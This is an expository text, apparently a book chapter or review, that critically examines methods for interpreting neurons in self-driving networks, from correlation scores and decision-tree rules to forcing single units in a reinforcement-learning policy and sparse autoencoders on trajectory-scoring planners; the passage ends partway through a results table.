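Plots of a few selected neurons can't show whether the rest of the network is as readable, so Farsang and colleagues scored whole networks. They took the absolute correlation between each neuron's activity and the car's trajectory and averaged it over all the neurons. The networks performed lane-keeping in closed-loop tests on summer and winter roads in VISTA, a simulator that uses recorded drives to generate the view from wherever the car has moved.

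In a 19-neuron network with NCP wiring, the average correlation was 0.66 in summer and 0.64 in winter. Replacing the LTC neurons with CT-RNN neurons, which have fixed time constants, hardly changed it (0.65 and 0.63). Fully connecting the LTC neurons didn't lower it either (0.66 and 0.70). The correlation was much lower only in a fully connected CT-RNN, at 0.40 and 0.32. Sparse wiring and variable time constants each seem to be enough on their own for a high correlation.

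The fully connected CT-RNN had 64 neurons, but its size is unlikely to have been responsible. In *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models*, Farsang and Grosu (2026) later gave nine types of fully connected network 19 neurons each and trained each type three times on the same lane-keeping task. The CT-RNN again had values of 0.39 and 0.32.

| Network type | Summer | Winter |
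|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| GRU | 0.395 | 0.368 |
| MGU | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| CT-RNN | 0.390 | 0.315 |
| LTC | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| LC-NA | 0.477 | 0.428 |
| LC-SA | 0.462 | 0.533 |
| LRC-NA | 0.652 | 0.693 |
| LRC-SA | 0.645 | 0.766 |

GRU and MGU are simpler relatives of the LSTM. The LC networks add an input-dependent capacitance to the CT-RNN, which changes how fast a neuron responds. The LRC networks add the same capacitance to LTC neurons. The suffix NA means a neuron uses one activation function for all its outgoing synapses, and SA means each synapse has its own.

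The three types with high correlations all have the input-dependent sum in the formula for $\tau_i$ above, which the LC networks lack. The plain LTC had the highest correlation of all in summer, which Farsang and Grosu overlook when they credit the LRC networks with correlations more than 1.5 times those of the other models. The standard deviations are large, between 0.24 and 0.32, so the ranking among the top three means little.

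These correlations are weaker evidence about manoeuvres than they may appear. Farsang and Grosu correlated each neuron with the network's own sequence of steering predictions, reasoning that the predictions follow the road. A high value therefore shows that a neuron's activity closely tracks the network's output. The 2024 study describes its comparison as one with the road's curvature, but in closed-loop driving the network's steering produces the car's trajectory, so much the same limitation applies. In an NCP, the average also includes the motor neuron, which is the output. Leaving it out would lower the summer value only slightly, from 0.66 to about 0.64.

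The measure gives a higher score to a neuron that copies the steering output than to one that detects bends. Suppose the output is −1 on left bends, 0 on straight road and 1 on right bends, and left and right bends each take up a quarter of the driving time. A neuron that copies the output has a correlation of 1. A perfect left-bend neuron, active on every left bend and silent otherwise, has an absolute correlation of only 0.82. A neuron that is equally active on all bends, perhaps because the car should slow down for them, has a correlation of zero.

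A neuron that copies the steering output also has the same activation whether the car is following a left bend, correcting a drift to the right or starting to move into the lane on its left, so you can't tell from its activation which manoeuvre the car is making.

A network can steer accurately without highly correlated neurons. In Farsang and Grosu's open-loop validation, the LSTM had a lower error than the LTC (0.145 against 0.181), and their errors were almost equal when sharp turns were weighted more heavily.

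### Turning a neuron's response into rules

A different approach is to compare each neuron with the car's situation. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, did this with decision trees. For driving, their method works as follows:

1. The trained network drives in a simulator, which records the car's state and every neuron's activation at each moment. The state consists of six numbers: speed, heading, sideways distance from the lane centre, deviation along the lane, heading error relative to the lane, and road curvature.
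2. For each neuron, a program fits a decision tree that predicts the activation from the state. The tree applies up to three tests in a row, each of which compares one of the six numbers with a threshold. Every final branch must contain at least 10% of the data, which prevents the tree from fitting rare accidents.
3. Each path from the top of the tree to a final branch becomes a rule that joins its tests with "and".
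4. A second decision tree learns to work backwards from the neuron's activation to the path.

In an invented example, one neuron's tree might predict an activation of 0.8 when the car is more than 20 centimetres right of the lane centre and pointing further right, and 0.3 when it is equally far right but pointing back towards the centre. If the activation is 0.75, the second tree matches it to the first rule.

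The fourth step is necessary because a car on the road doesn't have the simulator's exact measurements. It is also a demanding test of readability, since the situation must be inferred from a single activation. Wang and colleagues checked what share of the tests in each inferred rule was true of the car's actual state. In the driving task, the share was 60% for an NCP and between 52% and 62% for the other networks. That is not much better than choosing a rule at random, which would get half of the tests right if every test split the data evenly.

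### The mutual information gap

A network could have a tidy rule for each neuron and still be hard to interpret if several neurons responded to the same situations. Wang and colleagues measured this with the mutual information gap, which they adapted from research on image models. Mutual information is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For each rule, the gap compares the neuron that is most informative about it with the runner-up:

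$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H[P_k]}\left(I[z^{i^*};P_k]-\max_{j\neq i^*}\big(I[z^j;P_k]-I[z^j;P_k;P_{k^j}]\big)\right)$$

$K$ is the number of rules from all the neurons' trees. $P_k$ records whether rule $k$ holds at a given moment, and its entropy $H[P_k]$ is the uncertainty about it in bits. $z^{i^*}$ is the activation of the most informative neuron, and $I[z^{i^*};P_k]$ is the information this activation provides about the rule. The index $j$ runs over the other neurons.

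The last term corrects for overlapping rules. "Far right of the centre" and "slightly right of the centre" are related, so a neuron that tracks one also provides some information about the other. For each neuron $j$, $k^j$ is the rule it tracks best. The correction removes the information about rule $k$ that the neuron provides only because rule $k$ is related to $k^j$.

A rule that holds half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. If the most informative neuron provides 0.6 bits about it and the runner-up 0.2 after the correction, the gap for this rule is 0.4. The network's score is the average gap over all the rules. A score near 1 means that each rule has one neuron that almost determines it, and no other neuron is nearly as informative about that rule.

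Wang and colleagues lacked one of the distributions needed to compute the correction term exactly, so they used a lower bound on the runner-up's corrected information. Since the formula subtracts that information, the published gaps may be too high.

The other problem is that the measure can fail to penalise duplicate neurons, as it should. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and both track rule $k$ better than any other rule. The rule $k^j$ is then rule $k$ itself, so the correction cancels all of the second neuron's information about it, and the gap for that rule is as large as if the second neuron did not exist. Duplicates are a real possibility, since Hasani found that 92% of the variation in an NCP lies along one direction.

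### Results for lane following

Wang and colleagues trained six types of network to follow a lane, using about 200,000 pairs of camera images and driving commands. They tested each network in VISTA for 100 episodes of about 10 seconds. Their NCP was larger than the one in the Prius, with 20 interneurons, 8 command neurons and 2 motor neurons, one for steering and one for speed. They interpreted only the command neurons.

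| Network | Mutual information gap | Distance driven without a crash |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 0.390 | 100% |
| LSTM | 0.195 | 100% |
| GRU | 0.161 | 92% |
| ODE-RNN | 0.159 | 42% |
| CfC | 0.139 | 99% |
| Fully connected, not recurrent | 0.135 | 100% |

ODE-RNN and CfC are two other continuous-time designs. The NCP's gap is twice that of the next network. The NCP also led by smaller margins on two simpler tasks, balancing a simulated pendulum and controlling a simulated running robot. The results on those tasks are averages over five training runs, but the driving results are single values with no measure of spread, so other training runs could have produced a different driving margin.

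The NCP did less well on other measures. It ranked third, behind the LSTM and the GRU, on modularity, which measures whether each neuron is informative about only one rule. Its trees had about four rules per neuron with two tests each, slightly more than the GRU's.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small study in which participants saw a camera image and the rules inferred from the neurons, then predicted which of two steering angles the network would choose. Participants were right 65% of the time with the NCP's rules and 60% with rules from other networks, a difference within the reported spread. They were noticeably more satisfied with the NCP's rules and seem to have found them clearer.

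Wang and colleagues plotted the average activation of one of the command neurons against the car's heading error and its sideways distance from the lane centre. The activation distinguished more finely between situations when the car was right of the centre than when it was left of it.

This is more specific than a correlation with steering, but it still only describes where the car is. As with Pomerleau's units in ALVINN, the cause could be a left bend or a drift to the right on a straight road. The neuron might help the car return to its lane, which one could call a small manoeuvre, but its activation map alone can't show that it does.

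### Removing neurons one at a time

The more informative experiment is in an appendix to the paper. Some of the NCP's command neurons had rules that seemed unimportant for following a lane. Neurons 3 and 4 depended mostly on speed, with a slight dependence on sideways position. For neuron 7, the program found no useful test at all, so its tree had no branches. Wang and colleagues suspected that the car could do without these three, and removed each of the eight neurons in turn:

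| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the distance driven without a crash | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The intact network scored 1.00. Removing any of the three suspected neurons barely changed the score, while removing any of the other five lowered it drastically. There are 56 ways to choose three neurons out of eight, so a random guess would have been right less than 2% of the time. This is good evidence that the trees can separate neurons that matter from neurons that don't, at least in this network.

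It is much weaker evidence for any neuron's particular meaning. If a neuron brought the car back from the right side of the lane, removing it should mainly affect those recoveries. The total distance score can't be used to detect this, because the car leaves the road in every case. Wang and colleagues would have needed to start the car on the left and right of the lane and compare the results.

The damage may also come from how the neurons were removed. The appendix does not specify whether removing a neuron meant setting it to zero or to its average, and setting a normally active neuron to zero could disrupt the steering by itself.

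Neuron 4 shows that a neuron can be easy to read but matter little to the driving. Its activation follows speed closely enough for the program to find a clear rule. An engineer looking for a speed neuron in this network would find one and might wrongly conclude that it controls the driving.

### From lane following to larger planners

All the car results in this line of work come from networks that only follow a lane. Hasani removed lane changes, crossings and congestion from the recordings for the open-loop test because they were ambiguous. A junction is ambiguous for any network without a route command. A neuron that is active on left bends in such a network might do nothing at a junction, but this can't be tested because the network never learned to choose a turn.

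The decision-tree method also has difficulty with manoeuvres because, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, each rule describes a single moment. A car that is a metre right of the lane centre and pointing left could be recovering from a drift or halfway through a lane change. The six numbers are the same in both cases, so no rule based on them can distinguish the two. Wang and colleagues suggest extending the rules with temporal logic, which can express statements such as "has been moving left since the indicator came on".

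People also chose the six numbers in advance, and none of them describes other vehicles, traffic lights or pedestrians. If a neuron responded to the brake lights of the car in front, its tree would probably split on speed as the nearest substitute, or have no branches, like neuron 7's. This may not matter much in a simple lane-following task, but a planner for city driving depends on many things that such a list could leave out. The image features are also hard to name, and one later project added a variational autoencoder to a circuit policy so that chosen units would represent named concepts.

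A large planner probably would not be as readable as a 19-neuron controller. The Prius network outputs only one number while the car drives at a constant speed, so almost any neuron that affects the driving must be related to the curvature of the path. The planners of 2026 output positions several seconds ahead, often for dozens of proposals, and must account for traffic and the route. The NCP is probably readable partly because it has so little to represent. The task can't be the whole explanation, though, because LSTMs learned the same task with less orderly activity.

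Smaller networks also seem easier to interpret. Farsang and colleagues found that the average correlation in a CT-RNN with NCP wiring fell from 0.65 to 0.57 in summer when they went from 19 neurons to 64. Farsang and Grosu also report that adding neurons made their networks less interpretable, and they suggest that a small network has to learn a more meaningful feature in each neuron. If that is right, larger planners lack the size constraint that made these neurons readable.

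Wang and colleagues also tried their method on a larger network, a Decision Transformer that controls the simulated running robot. They read 128 numbers from its last hidden layer and obtained a mutual information gap of 0.17, slightly below average for that task. The 128 trees produced too many rules for a person to follow, so they built the rules from ten principal components instead, which captured 82% of the variation. Each component mixes all 128 numbers, so the shorter list no longer has a separate set of rules for each neuron.

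## Finding and forcing single units in a driving policy trained by reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues removed command neurons, which showed which ones the car needed but not what each one made it do. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of single units more directly, using an ordinary network with 512 hidden units. They searched for the unit whose activity best matched the car's speed or its distance from the side of the road. They then overwrote that unit's output during a drive to see whether the car would brake or change lane. All the tests were closed-loop drives in a simulator.

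The method, Policy Dissection, borrows from neuroscience. Electrically stimulating different areas of a monkey's motor cortex produces different movements, and neuroscientists have mapped which area produces which movement. Li and colleagues wanted a similar map for a neural network, so that a person watching the car could press a key to trigger a manoeuvre without retraining the network.

### The policy and the simulator

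In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error from a reward, not by imitating recorded drives. A policy is the network that picks the actions. The main policy in this study has two hidden layers of 256 units each, and its tanh activation function keeps every unit's output between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

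The simulator, MetaDrive, gives the policy numbers instead of camera images:

- 240 simulated lidar readings, each of which gives the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction, up to 50 metres away
- the car's own state, including its steering, heading, speed, and distances to the left and right boundaries
- the positions of checkpoints along the route, about 50 metres apart

The policy outputs steering, acceleration and braking. It earns reward for moving forward along the lane, with a small bonus for speed. It also earns 10 points for reaching the destination and loses 5 for a crash or a traffic violation.

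The 50 training maps had about two other cars each and no obstacles. The 20 test maps were new to the policy and had about six other cars each, with traffic cones and broken-down vehicles on the road. The policy had not learned to drive round obstacles in training, so there was plenty a person could help with.

### Matching a unit to the car's speed

To find a unit for speed, Li and colleagues ran the trained policy for five drives (episodes) and recorded the speed and the output of all 512 units at every step.

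A plain correlation between each unit and the speed could miss a good candidate. If a unit rises and falls with the same rhythm as the speed but a quarter of a cycle earlier, the correlation is zero. Li and colleagues therefore compared frequencies, using the short-time Fourier transform:

$$\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x)=\sum_{t} x_t\,W(t-d)\,e^{-i\omega t}$$

Here $x$ is a recorded series, such as the speed, and $\omega$ is a frequency. The window $W$ selects 64 steps around step $d$ and fades out towards both ends. It moves forward 16 steps at a time, so an episode of 304 steps gives 16 overlapping windows. The squared size of the result is the spectrogram, which gives the strength of each frequency around each moment:

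$$\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid x)=\left|\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega \mid x)\right|^2$$

The mismatch between a unit's series $z$ and the speed $s$ is the distance between their spectrograms:

$$\mathrm{Dis}(z,s)=\left\lVert \mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid z)-\mathrm{SG}(d,\omega \mid s)\right\rVert_2$$

Li and colleagues averaged this distance over the five episodes and chose the unit with the smallest average, which they call the motor primitive for speed. They used the same procedure to find a unit for the car's distance to the side of the road. The procedure works for any quantity that the simulator records.

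The rule always returns a unit, even if none of the 512 candidates follows the speed closely, and the best one can appear to follow it by chance.

The choice can also depend on the scale of measurement, because the published formulas have no step that puts speeds and activations on a common scale. Suppose the speed swings by 4 metres per second at one frequency, which gives it a power of 16 there, leaving out constants. Unit A swings by 0.1 at the same frequency and at no other. Unit B swings by 0.5 at that frequency and by 0.9 at an unrelated one. The distance from the speed is 16 − 0.01 = 15.99 for unit A and

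$$\sqrt{(16-0.25)^2+0.81^2}\approx 15.77$$

for unit B. The rule selects B, although most of its activity has nothing to do with the speed. Dividing the speed by 40 beforehand would reduce A's distance to zero, and the rule would select A.

### Setting the direction and strength

A spectrogram discards the timing of a signal, so a unit that falls whenever the speed rises can match as well as one that rises with it. To find the direction, Li and colleagues took the frequency $\omega^*$ at which the speed has the most power and compared the phases of the two signals there:

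$$p=\frac{1}{D\,N}\sum_{d}\sum_{N}\Big[\Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^*\mid m)\big)-\Phi\big(\mathrm{STFT}(d,\omega^*\mid s)\big)\Big],\qquad \rho = 1-\frac{|2p|}{\pi}$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the phase, $m$ is the chosen unit's series, and $p$ is the average phase difference over the $D$ windows of the $N$ episodes. If the unit moves in step with the speed, $\rho$ is 1. If it moves exactly opposite, $\rho$ is −1. (The Li and colleagues paper in the conference proceedings has a different formula for $\omega^*$, which selects the frequency at which the two spectrograms differ most. The later version described here makes more sense.)

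The value that replaces the unit's output is

$$v = c\,\rho$$

where $c$ sets the strength. Forcing the unit to $v$ should raise the speed, and forcing it to $-v$ should lower it.

The phase rule fits poorly with Li and colleagues' account of forcing. They describe it as applying the derivative of the quantity, so forcing the speed unit amounts to applying an acceleration. But a unit that sets the acceleration in normal driving would run a quarter of a cycle ahead of the speed, because the speed keeps rising until the acceleration returns to zero. Its phase difference would be $\pi/2$ and its $\rho$ would be 0. A unit that sets the deceleration would also have a $\rho$ of 0. The rule gives a clear direction only for a unit that moves in step with the speed or opposite to it, and such a unit may be tracking the speed instead of setting it.

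Li and colleagues would have noticed a wrong direction in the next step, because they usually chose $c$ by trying different values and watching what happened. The car's response is therefore partly a result of tuning and not purely a prediction from the recordings.

How strongly units are forced can matter a lot. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) forced units in a network controlling a simulated robot arm. Strong fixed values cut the arm's success rate from about 71% to as little as 1.8%, while values that a feedback controller adjusted at each step kept it near 71%.

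The driving experiments used fixed values for unit outputs, but Li and colleagues also tried feedback on a simulated four-legged robot. A controller set the turning unit's output according to how far the robot was from its target heading. The robot followed the target about as precisely as it did with the network's ordinary command input, but reacted slightly later. This network had learned to follow a turning command, so the unit might just have been relaying that command, as a left-turn unit in a planner can copy the route command.

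### Braking and changing lane

A person makes the car brake by pressing a key, which sets the speed unit to a negative value. Li and colleagues report that the car slows gradually and stays in its lane. If so, the rest of the policy continues to steer, and the unit affects speed much more than direction. They don't give a measurement of this, such as sideways drift during braking.

For a lane change, the software forces the unit that matches the distance to one side of the road. One unit is enough for both directions because moving away from the left side brings the car closer to the right, and its tanh output can be positive or negative. The forcing stops when the person presses another key or after a preset time.

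The unit therefore corresponds to the distance from the side at a given moment, and the person or the timer starts and ends the lane change. Li and colleagues have shown that forcing the unit moves the car sideways, but not that the network has a unit that stays active throughout a lane change.

A student project for the UCLA RL Course (2022), which reused the published code, lists the forced values for a PPO policy in MetaDrive. All the units are in the first hidden layer:

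| Action | Unit | Forced value |
|---|---|---|
| Change lane to the left | 1 | −8.5 |
| Change lane to the right | 1 | 7 |
| Brake | 249 | −20 |

A tanh unit can't produce any of these values in normal driving. If the weight from unit 249 to a unit in the second layer is 0.1, unit 249 can normally change that unit's input by at most 0.1. Forcing unit 249 to −20 changes the input by 2, which is enough to push the second-layer unit from 0 almost to its limit. The response shows that unit 249 can slow the car, but not that this is the unit's normal function. Forcing the unit to −1 and to 1 would have kept it within its natural range.

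### Results on the harder maps

Five people with driving licences took part in the experiments. Some trials used no automation. In others, the policy drove and the person could intervene either by taking over the steering, throttle and brake or by triggering the chosen units. Li and colleagues also trained a policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement learning algorithm, as well as two variants of the PPO policy, one with ReLU instead of tanh and one with six hidden layers of 128 units.

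| Who drove | Steps of human input | Reached the destination | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 405.57 | 95% | 0.47 |
| PPO policy alone | none | 75% | 3.37 |
| PPO, person takes over fully | 30.58 | 92% | 0.32 |
| PPO, person triggers units | 2.55 | 95% | 0.05 |
| SAC policy alone | none | 75% | 5.75 |
| SAC, person takes over fully | 26.52 | 90% | 0.42 |
| SAC, person triggers units | 2.85 | 95% | 0.80 |
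| PPO with ReLU, person triggers units | 4.65 | 88% | 0.35 |
| PPO with six layers, person triggers units | 4.88 | 90% | 0.48 |

The cost is the average number of time steps per drive in which the car was touching another vehicle, an obstacle or the pavement.

With unit triggering, the PPO policy reached its destination on about 19 of the 20 maps instead of 15, and it had hardly any collisions. This would be very unlikely if forcing the units had no consistent effect on the car, because a person whose brake key caused random swerves would have done worse than the policy alone.

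Much of the credit belongs to the people, though, who decided when to brake and which way to go round an obstacle. A person driving alone also reached 95%. Li and colleagues note that participants were better than the policy at choosing a lane and knowing when to stop. The policy handled the routine driving between interventions, which reduced the human input from about 406 steps to under 3.

The shared system also had a lower cost than a person driving alone (0.05 against 0.47). The participants drove with a keyboard, which is clumsy, so the controls may explain part of this gap.

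The comparison with full takeover is less favourable to unit triggering than it looks. The 30.58 steps under full takeover include every step the person drove, while the 2.55 steps under unit triggering count only key presses, and the software can hold a unit at its forced value for many steps after one press. Any button that starts a lasting action would therefore produce some of the twelvefold reduction. A useful comparison would be a key that applies the brakes for a second or two, or adds a fixed amount to the steering, without changing the hidden units. If that key worked as well, the benefit would come from the convenient interface, and finding the right unit would add little.

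Triggering units isn't always safer than taking over. For the SAC policy, the cost was 0.80 with unit triggering and 0.42 with full takeover, although more drives reached the destination with triggering.

Li and colleagues conclude from the ReLU and six-layer variants that the method doesn't depend on the network's architecture. Forcing units seems to work in both, but success was lower and cost higher than with the standard PPO policy. The table has no results for either variant driving without forced units, so we can't tell how much forcing them helped.

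### Tracking the units through training

Li and colleagues also looked at when the two units developed. They selected the speed unit and the side-distance unit in the trained PPO policy, then calculated how well each had matched its quantity at earlier stages of training. The speed unit's mismatch fell rapidly between epochs 20 and 30, while the policy's success rate rose rapidly. The side-distance unit's mismatch fell along with the share of drives in which the car left the road.

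They take this as evidence that units specialise as the policy learns to drive. This may be right, but they chose the two units with the smallest mismatches at the end of training, so one would expect larger mismatches earlier even if the units' activity fluctuated at random. They also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes a 1% improvement look the same as a 90% improvement. Curves for some of the other 510 units would show whether the decline in mismatch was specific to the chosen pair.

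Success and specialisation could also rise together without one causing the other. An untrained policy soon drives off the road, so its speed follows a different pattern from that of a policy that completes the route. A unit's match with the car's speed could improve simply because the car drives normally for longer.

### Would a random unit have worked as well?

Li and colleagues argue that their driving results establish causation as well as correlation, which is fair for the forced units. When a person changed one unit's output and left the rest of the network alone, the car braked or moved sideways. Because the test was closed-loop, this supports the claim that amplifying a unit produces a manoeuvre, at least when a person controls its duration.

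But neither the paper nor its appendix compares the chosen units with randomly chosen ones. This is the most serious gap, because the frequency matching is only useful if it finds units that work better than others. Every first-layer unit connects to all 256 second-layer units, and through them to the steering and the brakes, so many units might slow the car when forced to −20. To test the matching, one could force each of the 512 units at the same strength and record the changes in speed and sideways position. If the matched unit slowed the car more than nearly all the others, with little sideways movement, that would show the matching is useful.

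Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, included a random baseline of this kind in a simulated grid world where an agent chooses between two routes. The agent took the upper route 43% of the time normally and 45% with a random change to its activations. Three published methods that contrast activations from the two routes did little better, at 41% to 49%. Poupart and colleagues explain that the activations of a network without memory depend only on its current observation, so the activations at the fork are the same whichever route the agent then takes. The contrasts therefore come from places the agent reaches after choosing.

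The MetaDrive policy has no memory either, and its side-distance unit may match because it tracks where the car is, not because it sets where the car will go. Forcing the unit is the right way to check, and doing so moved the car, so the unit can influence the car's position regardless of why it matched.

A related problem is that the policy's inputs include the car's speed and its distance to each side, the same quantities Li and colleagues looked for in the hidden layers. A first-layer unit could match either one by copying an input, and forcing that unit would be close to giving the policy a false reading. The effect on speed is some evidence against this. If the unit only carried the speed reading, forcing it to a low value should make the car accelerate, because the policy earns reward for speed, but the car braked. Still, −20 is so far from any natural value that the second layer's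 response is hard to interpret. Changing the speed input itself and comparing the result with forcing the unit would test this more directly.

Li and colleagues tested the method only on networks that receive such lists of measurements, and they leave convolutional networks to future work. A planner that works from camera images has to extract the lane boundaries from pixels, and that information may be spread over many units. Forcing a single unit worked in MetaDrive, but it may not be enough in such a planner.

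Li and colleagues also didn't ablate the units to see whether the policy needs them to brake or change lane on its own.

### Later studies of driving policies

The students on the UCLA RL Course compared a PPO policy with and without unit triggering on three MetaDrive maps. The policy reached its destination on all three by itself, but with costs of 17, 8 and 1. When a person triggered the units, the cost was zero on every map. The students report one result per map and don't compare unit triggering with full takeover or with triggering random units, so their test confirms that the published settings work but adds little about why.

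The students also added two actions that combine braking with a lane change. They forced unit 20 to −20 for these actions, instead of using the usual braking unit, 249, without explaining why. If unit 20 also slows the car, the unit selected by frequency matching isn't the only one that can. They provide a video of the combined actions but no measurements.

A racing study from 2026 has a similar network but relies on correlation alone. Sivashangaran, Khairnar and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing*, trained a policy with PPO in a simulator and later ran it on a one-tenth-scale car. It has two layers of 64 tanh units, receives 170 depth readings and outputs throttle and steering. They correlated the units' activations with these outputs on the simulated training track:

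| Unit | Correlation with steering | Correlation with throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, unit 19 | +0.942 | −0.907 |
| Layer 1, unit 43 | −0.774 | +0.902 |
| Layer 2, unit 36 | −0.945 | +0.909 |
| Layer 2, unit 13 | 0.993 (direction only) | not given |

Sivashangaran and colleagues describe unit 19 as specialising in left turns and unit 43 in right turns. But unit 19's correlation of 0.942 with steering suggests that it follows steering in both directions. Its correlation with the throttle is almost as strong. If both correlations come from the same recording, steering and throttle must be correlated with each other at an absolute value of at least 0.71, so the data can't distinguish a steering unit from a throttle unit. The strong correlations in the second layer are even less surprising, because its units feed directly into the outputs.

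Three other units in the second layer (6, 33 and 57) may be better candidates for units linked to a manoeuvre. They are nearly inactive on straights, and their activity rises by more than 1,000% at the tightest point of a corner, where Sivashangaran and colleagues believe they take over control of the car. However, even a small rise from a baseline near zero can be a large percentage. The researchers did not ablate or force any of these units, although the network has only 128 hidden units and every one could be tested in a simulator.

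## Sparse features in planners that score candidate trajectories

Camera-based planners are much larger than the racing policy, and many compute a separate vector of a few hundred numbers for every path they consider. Motzkus and Bernhard, who found the feature for yellow road markings at left turns, trained SAEs on two such planners, GTRS and iPad, in a July 2026 study. They used data from recorded drives, named some of the sparse features, and measured their influence on the planners' scores. Removing three features from GTRS raised its benchmark score by almost 0.1.

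### Scoring thousands of candidate paths

GTRS grew out of an earlier planner, Hydra-MDP. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hydra-MDP*, took 700,000 paths from recorded human driving and grouped them into as many as 8,192 clusters. The centre of each cluster became one entry in a fixed vocabulary of paths, each four seconds long. In a new scene, the planner goes through these steps:

1. A small network turns each path in the vocabulary into a vector, and the planner adds an encoding of the ego state and route command.
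2. Transformer layers add information from the sensors to each vector.
3. Several small output networks, called heads, read the finished vector. One predicts how closely the path resembles human driving. Each of the others predicts how the path would do on one aspect of driving, such as avoiding collisions.
4. The planner combines the predictions into a cost and chooses the path with the lowest.

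The cost of a path in Hydra-MDP is

$$-\big(w_1\log S_{im}+w_2\log S_{NC}+w_3\log S_{DAC}+w_4\log(5S_{TTC}+2S_{C}+5S_{EP})\big)$$

where $S_{im}$ is the predicted resemblance to human driving. The other predictions concern collisions that would be the car's fault (NC), staying on the drivable area (DAC), keeping a safe time to collision (TTC), comfort (C) and progress along the route (EP). Li, Wang and colleagues found the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ by trying many combinations. To train the heads, they simulated every path in the vocabulary in every training scene, using the true positions of other road users, and taught the heads to predict the outcomes from sensor data alone.

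*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) extended this design into GTRS. One version trains on 16,384 paths and leaves out a random half each time, so that the scorer learns to judge unfamiliar paths. When driving, GTRS scores 8,192 fixed paths and 100 new ones that a separate network generates for the scene.

The other planner, *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025), has no fixed vocabulary. It starts with 64 rough proposals and refines them over four rounds. In each round, the network collects image information from around the positions where each proposal would put the car. A single head then predicts one overall score per proposal, so a researcher can't measure a feature's effect on a separate traffic-light score, as they can in GTRS.

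### The parts of the NAVSIM score

Both planners learn to predict the score of a benchmark called NAVSIM, which *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced. It uses recorded city driving and leaves out most scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. The second version of the benchmark has an extended score, for which *SparseDriveV2* (2026) gives this formula:

$$NC\times DAC\times DDC\times TLC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}$$

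DDC and TLC stand for driving in the correct direction and obeying traffic lights, LK for lane keeping, and HC and EC for two kinds of comfort. The first four parts of the score are penalties, and each is 1 if the plan breaks no rule. A plan that leaves the road gets a DAC of 0, which makes the whole score 0. Progress is the distance the car covers along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the scene could safely cover. The second version of the score, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) built in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, ignores any violation that the human driver also committed in the same scene.

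This formula tends to favour caution. Suppose a planner leaves the road in 25 of 100 scenes and the fraction on the right averages 0.8. With no other violations, its score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. A more cautious version leaves the road in 12 scenes, but its progress is 0.1 lower in every scene. This lowers the fraction by 0.1 × 5/16, or about 0.03, but the score still rises to 0.88 × 0.77, or about 0.68.

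### An autoencoder just before the scores

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their SAE at the vector that feeds directly into the heads. They chose this point because of that direct connection and because the vector summarizes everything the planner has computed about the scene and the path. They also wanted a vector of moderate size, around 256 numbers.

The candidate paths are fixed before the planner scores them, so a feature at the scoring stage can only change which one it selects. Gagvani and colleagues instead applied their SAE to the query from which their planner generates its proposals.

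GTRS also has a separate vector for each candidate, so a feature can be active for one path and inactive for another in the same scene. This makes features harder to name. The vector encodes the path's shape among other things, so a feature that is active whenever a left-going candidate wins may encode only that shape. Its activity would then not show whether the network has recognised a junction. One could test this by comparing how much the feature varies across scenes for the same path with how much it varies across paths in the same scene. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report such a comparison.

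### Choosing among twelve autoencoders

Motzkus and Bernhard trained three kinds of SAE on GTRS, as well as a combination of the last two:

- **TopK** SAEs keep the $k$ largest entries of the code, as in the basic version.
- **Matryoshka** SAEs must also be able to rebuild the vector from only the first part of the code, such as the first 64 features. This pushes general features to the front and leaves the later ones for details.
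- **Archetypal** SAEs can only use directions that are weighted averages of real activation vectors. Each feature therefore resembles a typical example from the data.

They also added a term to the loss that revives features which have stopped firing.

The comparison of the SAEs uses several measures. Dead features never fire on any input. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the planner's vectors that the SAE's reconstruction preserves, so a value of 0.98 means that 2% is lost. Ego correlation measures how well single features follow the car's speed, acceleration and route command. It is the average of the highest absolute correlation that any feature has with each quantity. A score of 1 would mean that every quantity has a feature that follows it perfectly.

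The last measure, ego probing, uses simple linear models, called probes, that read the whole code:

$$S_{probe}=0.5\,F_{cmd}+0.5\,R^2_{ego}-0.2\,\max(0,\;a_{sc}-a_{random})$$

$F_{cmd}$ is the F1 score of a probe that predicts the route command, and $R^2_{ego}$ measures how well another probe predicts speed and acceleration. A third probe predicts which recorded scenario the input came from. If its accuracy $a_{sc}$ is above chance, the score falls, because features that identify particular recordings have memorised them. Memorisation is a real risk because NAVSIM contains many moments from the same drives. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues, in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?*, had already found a feature in a different driving network that seemed specific to a single scene.

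These are the results for nine of the twelve SAEs. GTRS scored 0.524 without an SAE.

| Type | Features | Active at once | Dead | Explained variance | Ego correlation | Ego probing | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 0.965 | 0.710 | 0.823 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 0.981 | 0.757 | 0.845 | 0.418 |
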